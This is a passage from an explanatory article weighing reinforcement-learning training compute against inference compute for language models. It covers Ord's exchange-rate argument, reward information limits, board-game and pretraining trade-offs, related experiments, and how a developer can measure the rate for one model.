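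Falling prices make longer reasoning more affordable, but they don't determine whether a developer should buy RL or inference. If the price per token falls fivefold and people use the model as much as before, I falls fivefold too, which makes additional RL harder to justify. Cheaper chips also make RL cheaper. Some of the saving in tokens may come from additional RL, since Ord credits RL with letting o3 match o1 using a third of the tokens.

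In the forum discussion, Ord took a more moderate position than in his original essay, which had allowed only one more tenfold increase in RL. He expected developers to keep scaling pretraining, RL and inference together. He thought RL could grow about tenfold before matching pretraining and perhaps tenfold again after that, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

Ord also argued in the discussion that benchmarks understate the problem. RL works best on skills that a program can check and that developers care enough about to train, so benchmark scores have become a less reliable guide to a model's other abilities. Epoch AI's reply doesn't address this, though it notes that developers have recently put much of their effort into extending RL beyond mathematics and code.

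### How much information RL provides

Ord makes a separate argument about information in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, the model learns from every token it predicts. Each prediction can teach it at most about 16 bits, the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Later in pretraining, the model can infer most of that information from the context, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain.

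In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns at most 1 bit from a whole rollout. If p is the pass rate, the average information in the reward is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit of information per rollout when the pass rate is 50%, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 99%. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens per task, the ratio is about 3 million.

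These figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and Ord lists several reasons why they may matter less than they seem to. A reward that gives partial credit can carry more than 1 bit. Information about success at a useful task is also more useful than the exact wording of a stranger's comment on a website, which a model also learns in pretraining.

The longest run in Khatri et al. used 7,400 × 2,048 rollouts. Each pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so the rewards carried at most about 15 million bits, or 1.9 megabytes. This was enough to raise an 8B policy's pass rate to about 0.65. Training on a single problem also produced large gains in models that already knew a lot of mathematics. RL seems to need little information when it mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, and much more when the model has to learn something new.

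Ord presents the low information per token as consistent with the poor exchange rate, but a constant disadvantage can't explain a shallower slope. If the score is a + b log C, where C is compute, and RL makes use of only a fraction e of that compute, the score becomes

$$a + b\log(eC) = (a + b\log e) + b\log C$$

The curve starts lower but has the same slope. The slope falls only if e shrinks during training, which happens when answers keep getting longer. The information argument therefore explains why RL takes so much compute, but it explains the exchange rate only to the extent that answers got longer in OpenAI's runs.

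Ord explains RL's success by arguing that it greatly improves the skills it trains but does little for others. Training on mathematics has mixed effects on other skills, which partly supports this explanation.

### Exchange rates from board games and pretraining

Researchers had measured trade-offs between training and inference compute before reasoning models existed. Jones (2021) trained agents to play the board game Hex with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before each turn. Each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent reach the same strength with about 15 times less search compute, until it needed almost no search. Jones suggests that the trade-off exists because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

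The Hex agents were trained entirely by reinforcement learning, yet ten times as much training was worth 15 times as much inference, compared with three times as much in Ord's analysis. The two results don't contradict each other, because the Hex agents learned from nothing and the stronger ones also had larger networks, so their training corresponds to both pretraining and RL in a language model. The Hex result does show that RL training isn't always a poor substitute for inference.

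Villalobos and Atkinson repeated the experiment and found that the rate at which search could replace training changed with the agents' strength. For weak agents, it took about 1.6 orders of magnitude more search to replace one order of magnitude of training. For strong agents, 1.1 orders of magnitude more search replaced 1.6 of training. Close to perfect play, the agents needed both, so neither could replace the other. A rate measured at one level of ability may therefore not hold at another.

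They also estimated rates for language models, comparing inference mainly with pretraining. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a newer comparison on GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while the larger one needed 111,300. MIRI describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

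| Source and task | Increase in training compute | Inference increase with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 10 times | 15 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, step-by-step reasoning | 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, answers that are cheap to check | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |
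| MIRI, GPQA Diamond | 10 times | 14 times |
| Ord, AIME, RL compute only | 10 times | 3 times |

Ord uses rates like these to estimate how much more RL compute would match a jump between GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, he estimates that matching the jump with inference would take about 1,000 times more compute. Squaring that gives a factor of 1 million for RL. For xAI's data centre of 200,000 GPUs, that would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of the same size.

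The million-fold figure is very uncertain because squaring magnifies any error. Jones's rate gives 15 × 15 = 225 times more inference, which squares to an RL factor of about 50,000. Ord's earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, valued a tenfold increase in inference at 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude of pretraining, which puts the RL factor between 10,000 and 100 million.

His practical conclusion holds even at the low end. When RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, scaling RL by 10,000 times would multiply total training compute by about 5,000. If the RL slope is anywhere near his estimate, developers can't use RL alone to replace a pretraining jump as large as the one between GPT generations.

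### Experiments that vary training and inference together

A more direct test compares trained and untrained models at several levels of inference. Cheng, Huang and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models that they had trained on mathematics, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. They increased inference through repeated attempts, which help only if something can pick out a correct one, whereas Ord considered longer reasoning.

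On most mathematics tests, RL training improved the models' results with one attempt per problem but worsened them with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues also found. A developer who can check that many attempts would do better on those problems without the RL run. On BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection, RL raised the share of problems Qwen3 solved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

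The BoxNet result shows why more compute at inference can't always replace training. If the untrained model had a 3.8% chance of solving each problem, 1,024 attempts at each would have solved practically all of them. It solved only a third, so its pass rate on most of the rest must have been below about 0.3%. Further attempts would solve few additional problems while using rapidly increasing amounts of compute.

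The RL run was fairly small, with 200 steps of 512 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, or about 1.6 million answers in total. Generating an answer and training on it takes about four times as many FLOP as only generating it, so with answers of equal length, the run used as much compute as making 1,024 attempts at each of 6,400 questions. A developer with more hard questions than that would use less compute on the RL run than on the attempts. The run was clearly worthwhile for BoxNet, but for the mathematics tests it was worthwhile only if users see one or a few answers.

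The researchers also compared the approaches the models used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each model. RL reduced the average number of different approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66, which helps to explain why the trained model gained less from extra attempts. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that didn't appear in the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. The untrained model might have used those approaches in a larger sample.

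More compute at inference can also make results worse. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) describes a machine translation experiment that switched reasoning on or off separately in RL training and at inference. On about 18,100 sentence pairs, reasoning before translating at inference lowered COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, by slightly over one point. Training with reasoning gave marginally better translations but took more compute. Ord's exchange rate assumes that longer reasoning helps, so it doesn't apply to a task like this.

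*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds pretraining to the choice by setting a model's size, its pretraining data and its number of attempts per question together, under limits on training and inference compute. When developers plan for many attempts, the best model is smaller and trains on more data than the usual pretraining rule recommends, because each attempt with a smaller model takes less compute. The predictions held after post-training, although models trained on more data were harder to fine-tune. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore reduce inference compute before RL begins.

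### Measuring the rate for one model

The exchange rate varies with the task, the training method and the model's ability, so a developer is better off measuring it than using Ord's figure. Two checkpoints from the same RL run are enough for a first estimate, if the later one has had ten times as much RL compute. The developer tests both with several token limits, each about three times the previous one, and plots accuracy against the number of tokens actually used.

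If the earlier checkpoint needs m times as many tokens to match the later one, the earlier tenfold increase in RL was worth an m-fold increase in inference. The condition for choosing more RL becomes

$$9rP < (m-1)\,I$$

Suppose a developer has spent $2 million on RL and expects to spend $20 million on inference. Increasing RL spending tenfold would add $18 million. If getting the same gain from longer answers takes 2.5 times as much inference spending (m = 2.5), that would add $30 million, so more RL is cheaper. If m = 1.5, it would add only $10 million, so longer answers are cheaper.

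The measured m describes the last tenfold increase in training, and the next one will help less if the training curve is flattening towards its ceiling. If the earlier checkpoint can't match the later one's accuracy with any number of tokens, m is undefined and only further training can help. If neither checkpoint improves with more tokens, the developer should instead compare more RL training with using a better-pretrained model.
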